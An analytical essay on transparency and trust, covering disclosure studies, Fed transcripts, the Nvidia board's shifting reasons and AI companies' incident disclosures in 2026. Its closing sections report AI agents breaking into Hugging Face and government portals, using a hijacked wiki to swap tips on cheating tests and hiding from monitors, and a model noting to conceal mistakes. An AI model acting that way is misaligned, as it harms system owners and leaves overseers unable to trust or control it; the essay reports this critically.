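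*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 per cent of those 265 felt that key information was missing, but about 91 per cent complained that the statements were incomprehensible. These figures are only a rough guide, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and the survey had no comparison group. Still, the second complaint suggests that publishing hundreds of technical pages may not win trust.

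Safety advocates face a similar choice when they brief a legislator. If they say which parts of the evidence are weak, they may lose the vote on a bill, but the legislator has more reason to believe their next briefing.

### Admitting to the use of AI

The vaccine's drawbacks were not the health authorities' fault, but people who disclose something about their own conduct often lose trust. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that trust fell every time people admitted to using AI at work. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor dropped by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20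 per cent less.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. Trust also fell among participants who often used AI themselves, though it fell slightly less among participants who viewed technology favourably.

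In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann tried to find out why (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Half were told that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. This group trusted him less, with an average score of 2.38 against 2.81 in the other group, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. They also found his behaviour less typical of a manager, and thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that his behaviour seeming untypical made him seem less committed and less authentic, which in turn reduced trust. They measured these judgements without manipulating them, so the order is uncertain. If they are right, the loss of trust should shrink as using AI at work becomes normal. Most people also think a letter of dismissal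 deserves some personal effort, so the gap might be smaller for a delivery schedule.

These results do not show that people punish honesty. The participants who trusted the director more did not know that he had used AI, so the gap in trust reflects both how the others reacted to his use of AI and how they reacted to hearing about it from him. His honesty could have raised their trust, but by less than his use of AI lowered it. To measure the effect of honesty, researchers need to compare people who learn something from the person responsible with people who learn the same thing from someone else. Schilke and Reimann made that comparison in their earlier work, and trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the information.

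The amount of detail also matters, according to a small Dutch study. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles written with the help of AI. Some articles had no notice about this, some had a one-line notice that an AI tool had been used, and some had a paragraph explaining what the tool had done, stating that human editors had reviewed the text and giving an address for reporting errors. Trust was about the same with the one-line notice as with none, but the paragraph lowered both trust and the number of people willing to subscribe. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

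Readers of the detailed notice were also the most likely to spend a token to see an article's source. The researchers used this as a sign of distrust, though participants said in interviews they had checked mainly because a topic interested them. By O'Neill's standard, a notice succeeds if it leads readers to check a source, even if fewer of them subscribe.

### Confessing before being found out

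In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared an organisation disclosing its use of AI with news reports revealing it. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Some participants saw a label on each message saying that AI had generated or edited it. Others saw no label, but learned after the last message that news reports had revealed the CDC's use of AI and its decision not to disclose it.

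The early label made the messages less credible, by about 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but did not clearly reduce trust in the CDC itself. Late exposure did reduce that trust, and participants who learned the truth from the news rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who had seen the label from the start. Part of this gap may come from the design, since the late group read an explicit accusation of concealment immediately before rating the agency, although the public would hear about concealment in roughly the same way.

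Participants who saw neither the label nor a news report did not suspect AI. They found the messages more credible than people who saw the label did, and learned more from them, so saying nothing would have worked best for an agency sure of never being caught. Long and colleagues say that people who saw the label knew 17 per cent less of the content, but the figure appears to be a fall in the odds of a right answer. Because people answered about 79 per cent of the questions correctly, this amounts to roughly three percentage points.

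Whether disclosure pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a fault costs an organisation b points of trust however people learn of it, and hiding it costs k more if it comes out. Disclosing costs b for certain. Staying silent costs p(b + k) on average, where p is the chance that the secret gets out. An organisation that cares only about trust should disclose when

p > b / (b + k)

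For the CDC, b was close to zero and k was about half a point, so even a small chance of exposure would justify a label. If b and k are both 5, disclosure is the better choice once exposure is more likely than not. If b is 45 and k is 5, disclosure is better only if exposure is at least 90 per cent likely. Hiding something serious presumably damages trust more than hiding something trivial, which would lower that threshold. Even so, the organisations with the worst secrets, which outsiders most need to know, have the least to gain from volunteering them.

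Secrets about AI companies come out fairly often because many employees know them, some leave, and courts can order people to testify, as OpenAI's former directors found. People also tend to overestimate how harshly others will judge them for confessing a secret. Researchers ran 12 experiments on such confessions and concluded that the fear is "overblown" (Becker's Hospital Review's *The overblown fear fueling workplace secrecy*). One of them, Amit Kumar, explained that people who confess think about what they are admitting, while listeners also notice the honesty it takes to admit it.

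Lawyers and public relations advisers call announcing one's own bad news first "stealing thunder". Most experiments find that it leaves a wrongdoer with a better reputation than exposure by someone else. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2024), Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues studied what a person should say when doing it. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about an outspoken anti-corruption politician whose team had taken money from a banned donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee, and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was coming forward, or described the investigation that had uncovered the donation.

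Across this and five similar experiments, both additions made the confessor seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. He revealed nothing more about the donation itself. So an organisation that cannot yet describe a failure in full, because it is still investigating or the details are dangerous, could still gain trust by explaining how it found the problem and why it is reporting it. The explanation has to reflect well on the organisation, so a company that came forward only because an employee threatened to tell the press would gain little by saying so.

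Denial works while the facts are in doubt, but confession works better once they are bound to come out. In Ferrin and colleagues' experiments, denying a charge of dishonesty worked better than apologising, but the truth stayed unknown. In the experiments on stealing thunder, everyone learns of the fault, either from the party responsible or from someone else.

The effect of self-disclosure also depends on the company's reputation and the type of crisis. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that companies with a poor reputation suffered much less from bad news when they announced it themselves, but for companies with a good reputation it made no difference who announced it. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that coming forward protected trust in a brand when the crisis was moral, but gave no advantage when the crisis involved a harmful product. Customers may care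 mainly about the fault when a product is faulty, whereas coming forward about a moral failing is itself evidence about the company's morals. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, a comparison of six pairs of real crises, adds that self-disclosure may work differently in different cultures.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a company the public already suspects would gain more from reporting its own misconduct, such as breaking a promise to test a model, than from reporting that the model itself was faulty. Safety reports mostly concern faulty models, which is what safety researchers most want to read about, but a company guided only by its reputation would be less inclined to publish that information than to admit misconduct.

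A law could require disclosure, but Schilke and Reimann warn that a weakly enforced rule would put the companies that obey it at a disadvantage. If half of companies report their failures as required and the other half hide theirs without being caught, the honest half will look worse. Strict enforcement raises the chance that hidden failures are exposed, so every company is better off disclosing them.

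### When trust ought to fall

Nearly all of these studies count a rise in trust as a success and a fall as a failure. That makes sense only if people trusted the organisation too little to begin with. Suppose outsiders know nothing about ten AI companies and give each a trust score of 60 out of 100, when five deserve 80 and five deserve 30. If all ten publish their safety records and outsiders read them correctly, average trust falls from 60 to 55. An experimenter who measured only the average would conclude that disclosure had failed, even though every company now had the score it deserved.

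*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) describes trust in AI as calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. The term can also describe trust in organisations. To find out whether disclosure improves calibration, researchers would have to check whether it leads people to trust good organisations more and bad ones less.

A few experiments in Ripamonti's review come close to testing this, and their results conflict. In Argentina, people who read that their local government had missed its targets trusted it less than people who read that it had met them. In a Dutch experiment, publishing the results of air pollution policy made the government seem more competent whether the results were good or bad. In another Dutch experiment, people trusted the government more after reading strongly positive messages than after reading a slightly balanced one. If these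 Dutch results are typical, an organisation can sometimes raise trust by publishing evidence that ought to lower it, or by leaving out unfavourable evidence.

The penalties for using AI are just as hard to judge. A student who trusts a professor less for grading with AI may be right that the professor read the essay less carefully. But the CDC's messages were its own professionally produced posts, made without AI as far as the researchers knew. Participants who found them less credible because of the label were doubting sound medical advice.

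Misplaced trust can be more dangerous than distrust. DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* argues that when political leaders played down the pandemic, distrusting the government was sometimes the healthiest choice. A regulator who relies on an AI company's safety tests is in a similar position if the tests are poor. Publishing the tests would reduce trust in the company and might prevent an accident. The same applies to the people who check the company. When METR disclosed that fear of losing access had affected the drafting of its report on the Hugging Face attack, some readers must have trusted the report a little less, and they were right to.

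Disclosure can also make an organisation more trustworthy without making anyone trust it more. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), a meta-analysis of 56 studies, found that transparency reduces government corruption by a small but significant amount. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and Cucciniello, 2017), which reviewed 187 studies, found that transparency had a better record of reducing corruption and improving financial management than of raising trust. The effect on corruption was larger for information published online, which did less than average for trust. A likely reason is that officials behave better when even a few auditors or journalists might read the accounts, while most citizens never read them and so have no reason to change their opinion. Similarly, an AI company that has to publish its safety tests may run better ones because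 a few specialists will read them, which would make people safer even if they still distrusted the company.

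## Whether published reasons suffice when the discussion stays closed

A board or safety committee can publish its reasons for a decision and keep the discussion private. Judges do this when they publish opinions but deliberate in secret. The European Central Bank also did it until 2015. Its president explained each interest rate decision at a press conference, but the minutes were to stay closed for 30 years, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. This compromise seems to suit AI companies, whose staff could argue freely about a dangerous model while outsiders learned why the company had released it or held it back. It works only if people deliberate better in private and outsiders believe reasons they cannot check against the discussion.

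### Why people may talk more freely in private

The political scientist David Stasavage set out the case for closed negotiations in "Open-Door or Closed-Door?" (2004). The people a negotiator represents often can't tell whether the negotiator shares their interests. If they can watch the talks, any concession looks like disloyalty, so even a loyal negotiator may refuse sensible compromises and the talks may fail. If they see only the final deal, which depends on both sides, refusing to compromise does less for the negotiator's reputation. Two AI companies discussing a joint slowdown in public would face this problem, because each company's investors would watch for weakness. But privacy also makes it easier for a disloyal negotiator to give too much away.

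The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later said that they would never have agreed on one in public. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay then published the case for adopting it in the Federalist essays. Hamilton defended a four-year term for the president, although notes published decades later show that at the convention he had proposed a president who could serve for life. Secrecy may have made the agreement possible, but it also kept readers of the essays from knowing that Hamilton had wanted something else.

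In "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), the economist Andrea Prat argued that when experts worry about their reputations, showing the public what they decide can do harm, whereas showing how their decisions turned out usually helps.

An example shows why. Suppose that seven new AI models in ten are safe, and that a member of a safety committee tests one of them. A skilled member always gets the right answer and an unskilled one is right half the time. Both kinds are equally common, and nobody knows which kind this member is, including the member. If members report honestly, skilled ones say "safe" 70 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the member is skilled is then

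P(skilled | "safe") = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58%

P(skilled | "dangerous") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

A member who finds a danger can therefore look cleverer by keeping quiet about it.

Now suppose the public later learns whether the model was dangerous. A member who turns out to be right has a 67 per cent chance of being skilled, and one who is wrong is certainly unskilled. If a member's test indicates danger, it has a 56 per cent chance of being right. Reporting the danger therefore gives the member an expected reputation of about 38 per cent, against 29 per cent for calling the model safe, so the member now does better by being honest. But if the committee stops the release, nobody may ever learn whether the model would have done any harm, and the member who gave the warning may never get credit for it.

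Hansen and colleagues cite models in which experts who know how good they are take unusual positions to show off, especially when people are watching. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether being watched will make a particular committee conform.

### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts, and soon afterwards to publish all future ones after a five-year delay.

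Researchers could now compare what members said when they thought their discussions would stay private with what they said once they knew the public would see them. Greenspan had told Congress that year that he feared members would stop testing half-formed ideas and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, built a model of committee members who care about their careers and tested it on a new dataset drawn from the Fed's deliberations. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman after 1993. This supports Greenspan's fear, but Hansen and colleagues pointed out that comparing averages before and after the change can mislead. The economy also changed over those years, and members may have had less to disagree about.

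To get round this, Hansen and colleagues compared new members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy in the same meetings, but new members had more reason to care about the transcripts, because outsiders had not yet made up their minds about them. In a simplified version of the model they drew on, outsiders who see a member perform give the new evidence a weight of

h / (k + h)

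where k is how much they already know about the member and h is how clearly they can see the performance. Publishing transcripts raises h. If h doubles from 1 to 2, the weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for a newcomer with a k of 1, but only from 1/11 to 1/6 for a veteran with a k of 10. The newcomer's incentive to impress people grows about twice as much. If newcomers changed their behaviour more than veterans did after 1993, concern for their reputations is a likely cause.

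The researchers measured behaviour with an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They applied it separately to the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members discuss the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates, with less preparation.

After 1993 the meetings became more scripted and more quantitative, with less back-and-forth. Compared with veterans, new members used more figures and covered more topics in the first part, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. In the second part they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, so publicity seems to have made them more timid as well as more diligent.

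Hansen and colleagues then tried to weigh the benefit from better preparation against the harm from conformity. They measured a member's influence by whether colleagues later took up the topics the member had raised, giving more weight to influential colleagues. New members gained influence after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers concluded that the benefit was at least as large as the harm.

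That conclusion is plausible but rests on an indirect measure, because colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything from it. The transcripts also could not show whether members had begun to settle their disagreements in private before the meeting. The five-year delay probably softened the effect too, and a member of an AI company's safety committee would have more to fear if their words were published the next month.

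The conformity may have affected the committee's discussions more than interest rates. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred policy change passes almost one-for-one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Their arguments can still shape how the committee sees its options and risks, so the debate loses something when a new member stops objecting, even if the vote would have been the same.

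The most useful result for an AI company is that publicity improved the prepared part of the meeting but inhibited the spontaneous part. A safety committee could ask each member to write an assessment of a model before meeting, publish those assessments later with the dangerous details removed, and keep the debate private. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and members might write more cautiously knowing their assessments would be published, but the aim would be to encourage careful preparation while avoiding most of the timidity.

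The transcripts also showed a weakness in publishing only reasons. The economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko noted that the committee's public statements usually sound unanimous, though its internal debates rarely are. Members held systematically different beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy, and these differences mattered more than disputes about the data. Someone who read only the statements would have learned the official reasons but overestimated how many members they convinced.

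An AI company could mislead people by announcing that its safety committee had judged a model safe without disclosing that the committee had split five to four. Courts deal with this problem by publishing the vote and letting dissenting judges explain their reasons, while keeping the discussion secret.

### Whether people accept reasons without the discussion

In "When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?" (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam report experiments in which people read fictional accounts of representatives making decisions in schools and said how far they accepted the procedure. The accounts differed in whether the representatives met behind closed doors, whether they carefully justified the decision afterwards, and whether others could follow the discussion.

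People accepted the procedure more readily when the representatives gave careful reasons for a decision made in private. Opening the discussion increased acceptance further only when the representatives behaved almost ideally, listening to each other and arguing on the merits. Real boards seldom meet that standard, and people might accept an open meeting full of bargaining and interruptions less readily than a closed one followed by a good explanation.

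This is encouraging for the compromise, but the readers had little reason to think the representatives were lying. A false justification written with equal care would presumably have worked as well. The experiments therefore support giving reasons as a way to win acceptance, but they do not show whether those reasons help people tell honest decision-makers from dishonest ones.

The effect of transparency may also depend on the subject of the decision. In a separate experiment, de Fine Licht found that transparency did more to increase acceptance of decisions about matters such as culture and leisure than of decisions that traded money against people's lives and health. People may dislike seeing anyone weigh lives against costs, however sensible the reasoning. An AI company that published how much public risk it had accepted for an earlier release could expect a similar reaction. That would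 be a poor reason to hide the calculation, since the people bearing the risk have an obvious interest in it.

### What companies must say when an executive leaves

Companies listed in the United States have to explain only some departures. They report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The law firm Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025) lists the departures they must report, including those of directors, the chief executive, the president and the chief financial officer.

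When a chief executive leaves, the company must disclose the departure and its date but need not say why. The rule for directors is stricter. If a director resigns over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or is removed for cause, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and file any letter the director writes about them. A director who wants to avoid a fight can leave without stating a disagreement.

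Securities law also forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, so they are in nearly the same position as the seller in Grossman's model, who may stay silent but may not lie. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023, so these rules did not cover Altman's dismissal. But a listed company could have published even less than OpenAI did about why it dismissed its chief executive.

In "Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?" (2017), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, their companies had worse profits and share returns, and were more likely to correct their accounts or face a fraud lawsuit. If Grossman's argument held here, investors would have treated an unexplained departure as bad news and marked the shares down at once. The poor returns that came later suggest that investors were too trusting,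 like the players who overestimated hidden numbers in Jin, Luca and Martin's game.

The study did not test whether an explanation would have helped. This is hard to test with real companies because they are more willing to explain a harmless departure, such as a retirement, than a damaging one. If shares fall less after explained departures, it may be because those departures were less serious.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return at Nvidia

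In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, gave a series of reasons for parting with its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then for taking him back. The New York Times had reported on 29 October that American intelligence linked Huang to a former executive of a Singapore company whom some officials suspected of working for China's security ministry. According to *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026), no public evidence has shown that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. On 8 November Huang admitted to employees that he had had an affair.

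The table draws on the company's announcements, Hanson's account of its call with analysts on 17 November, and what employees heard the next day, as reported by Tian (2026) in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*.

| Date | What the board did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November | Opened an investigation and expressed confidence in Huang | Reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him |
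| 12 November | Announced his resignation | None |
| 17 November | Told analysts it did not intend to reinstate him | Personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct |
| 18 November | Told employees why it had acted | Personal conduct and a "lack of candor" |
| 23 November | Reinstated him by a unanimous vote | It was satisfied with his candour, and the government's input had removed any worry about national security |

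When Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, it thanked him for "immeasurable contributions" and did not mention any misconduct. Tangermann (2026) reported in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* that the shares fell more than 14 per cent at the opening and then recovered to a loss of about 7 per cent. Investors could read about the scandal in the newspapers, and EconoTimes reported in *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) that the shares had been dropping since October amid wider doubts about the value of AI companies, so the fall should not be blamed on the missing explanation.

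The chairman, Harvey Jones, gave the first reason on the 17 November call and refused to take questions about it. Eight analysts then asked questions for about 20 minutes, and none mentioned Huang by name. A company can evidently refuse to discuss a subject without a confrontation if its audience has other things to ask about, in this case record revenue of $115.8 billion.

The explanation for Huang's return was harder to accept. The board had told employees on 18 November that he had not been candid, and five days later Nvidia announced that "a series of discussions and meetings" with him had satisfied the directors. It did not disclose what he had not been candid about or what he had said to change their minds. The outside lawyers the board had hired were still investigating. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Linda Ford, head of a professional body for company secretaries,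 as saying that boards can change their minds but shareholders "will want to understand what changed".

The board's published reasons also seem incomplete. President Trump told CNBC that he had persuaded the directors to bring Huang back, and Kahn reports that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for it. The company's announcement mentioned only input from "senior levels" of the government in connection with national security. Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) quoted the strategist Steve Sosnick, who thought it impossible to tell how much the government had mattered compared with the shareholders. The directors may really have been satisfied with Huang's answers, but readers of the announcement could not tell whether the board would have reinstated him without the president's call.

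Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent that day, their biggest daily gain since May 2003. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Kahn that the market's reaction suggested the board had served its shareholders well. That may be right, but the price rose because investors wanted Huang, and would have wanted him whether or not they believed the board's reasons. But an official who has to rely on Huang's word about where Nvidia's chips end up has good reason to ask what the directors had found wrong with his candour. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "reckless" and asked the administration to name the officials who had advised the board.

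### When reasons alone are believed

Whether outsiders should believe a published reason depends heavily on whether anyone could find out if it was false. Suppose 60 of every 100 boards have a respectable reason for a decision and 40 have an embarrassing one. If nobody can check, all 100 will give a respectable reason, and a sensible reader will be 60 per cent confident that a given board's real reason was respectable, the same as if the boards had said nothing. If the risk of exposure persuades 30 of the 40 to admit the truth or stay silent, 70 boards will still give a respectable reason and 60 of them will be telling the truth, so the reader's confidence in each of those 70 statements should rise to 86 per cent.

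Outsiders may want to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones and whether they were good. A record of the discussion helps establish whether they were the real ones, and a reviewer can read it without publishing it. Judging whether the reasons were good requires evidence about the world. WilmerHale's published summary of its review of Altman's dismissal answered only the question of whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

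The Fed's reasons are unusually easy to check. The committee explains itself several times a year, and outsiders can compare its judgements with later inflation and unemployment figures and eventually read in the transcripts what members argued. Nvidia's directors were explaining a decision they may never face again. Their statement that Huang had satisfied them described their own state of mind, which no outsider could test. If their lawyers' findings are published, readers will at least be able to judge whether the directors were reasonable to be satisfied.

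Confirmation helps most when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. The government's assurance about Huang would have carried more weight if the president had not been campaigning for his return. An AI company's reason for delaying a model becomes more believable if an independent evaluator who has read the committee's papers agrees that it was the real reason.

The company also has to arrange the check before it makes the decision. A board that decides afterwards which minutes to keep or show can leave out the embarrassing ones. The board could promise in advance to keep a full record of every major safety decision and to release it after five years, or show it to an examiner within weeks. The Fed's experience suggests that some new members would then argue less freely but come better prepared.

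## Whether secrecy explains the distrust of AI safety advocates in 2026

Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the leaders of four rival AI companies all endorsed slowing AI development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed by the evening. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wanted the companies to admit outside evaluators and agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The hardest step would be an international "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves.

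Three days later, Olson wrote that quick action was unlikely because few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

### What the critics objected to

Many of the objections were about money. Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that could raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, while its leaders warned that its technology might destroy humanity. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but pointed out that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

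David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the companies of regulatory capture, meaning they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. On the night of the announcements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

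Critics also distrusted the safety organisations for their former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and their free use of the companies' models. Olson reported that critics objected to funding from groups worried about human extinction as well, and that some thought the research lacked substance.

None of these complaints depends on secrecy, because the share sale, the researchers' former employers and the companies' lead were all public knowledge.

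Other people simply disagreed with the proposal. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators working inside the companies, but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, President Trump warned companies that they could face criminal and regulatory action for slowing down. More disclosure might have satisfied Nadella, who was partly objecting to a closed process, but it would hardly have changed the others' minds.

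The accusations of self-interest also predated the autumn's scandals. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. OpenAI's late disclosures in September may have strengthened these existing suspicions.

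saanyaojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, defended Amodei against the charge of capture by pointing out that he had made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Suppose a sincere executive would call for limits with a probability of 0.9 whether ahead or behind, and a self-interested one would do so with a probability of 0.8 when ahead but only 0.3 when behind. A call for limits from the leader then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, while the same call from a company that is behind multiplies them by 3. Amodei's earlier statements are therefore much better evidence of sincerity than the September essay. But a company that is behind also gains if the leader has to slow down. If a self-interested executive in that position would call for limits with a probability of 0.6, the multiplier is only 1.5.

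Zuckerberg and Huang had interests too. Meta was trying to catch up, and a slowdown would make buyers' need for Nvidia's chips less urgent. Outsiders who dismissed arguments because of the speaker's self-interest would have to ignore nearly everyone who spoke that week.

### Ties that the advocates disclosed themselves

Some critics rejected even safety organisations that disclosed their conflicts of interest. METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, had stated that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised METR's candour but quoted the statement as evidence that METR could not be a meaningful check. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges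 also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

METR's candour thus seems to have made Gyges see it as more honest, while also giving Gyges an argument against granting it power. It is reasonable to hold both views, just as a judge who admits to being the defendant's cousin is honest but should still not hear the case.

Secrecy and conflict of interest are harder to separate when the conflict is hidden. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing, and found extensive financial and staffing ties to AI companies and to charities linked to effective altruism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised the forum's rules on independence, partly because they let an evaluator's donors hold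 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing those stakes would not make the evaluator independent, but it would let readers discount a report when its funders stood to profit from it.

### How OpenAI's incidents came out

Secrecy matters more in the reactions to OpenAI's misbehaving agents. Outsiders learned about some incidents promptly from the company, learned about others months late, and heard about at least one from other people.

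OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. It had little chance of keeping this quiet, because Hugging Face had already publicly reported an attack by an AI agent. Critics then questioned the terms of the investigation that METR's staff helped carry out. Representative Greg Casar wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope", and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage had already been destroyed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Prompt disclosure did not satisfy these critics, but it did at least mean that their objections were about the evidence.

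By contrast, independent researchers revealed the earlier hijacking of a German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had used it for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

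Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this denial did not address the allegation about executives. OpenAI had earlier refused to answer a question from Representative Pat Ryan about similar cases, and he promised hearings if the Democrats won the House. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while reporting to the European Union. Both men were accusing OpenAI of concealment, but Bores had already been campaigning for AI regulation, and the case gave him a strong argument for it.

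Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's reply that it was "past time for us to define standards" for reporting such incidents. It is fair to say the industry needs standards, but a company can answer a direct question from a member of Congress without them.

OpenAI itself told the Australian government about another incident, but nearly three months late. An agent researching medical spending had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents from which the delay can be divided into stages, using Australian dates.

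| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's security team found the breach in a review of old test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, increasingly, the Australian government |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it somewhat earlier. Even so, most of the delay before it told Australia came from failing to notice what its agent had done, which is a failure of competence. The 29 days of silence that followed raise questions about integrity, as does the way OpenAI then told Australia, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

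Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". The anger was out of proportion to the harm, which suggests that the late notice mattered. But Marles also called it the first known case of an AI agent getting into Australian government systems without permission, so the break-in itself could have caused anger even if OpenAI had reported it promptly in August.

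The government also kept the breach from the public, but for a much better reason. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later. The officials' messages show that they worried OpenAI might announce it first.

### Nineteen published cases

The exposure of the wiki episode pushed OpenAI to disclose incidents more regularly. On 17 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The email to Australia also came less than a week after the wiki report, although OpenAI had started the review that found the breach well before then.

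Some of the published cases were embarrassing. In one, a model in training left notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes and "be transparent only if asked". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the total had reached 19 by 16 October. The four new cases all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the two that OpenAI marked as critical, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not publicly name the government.

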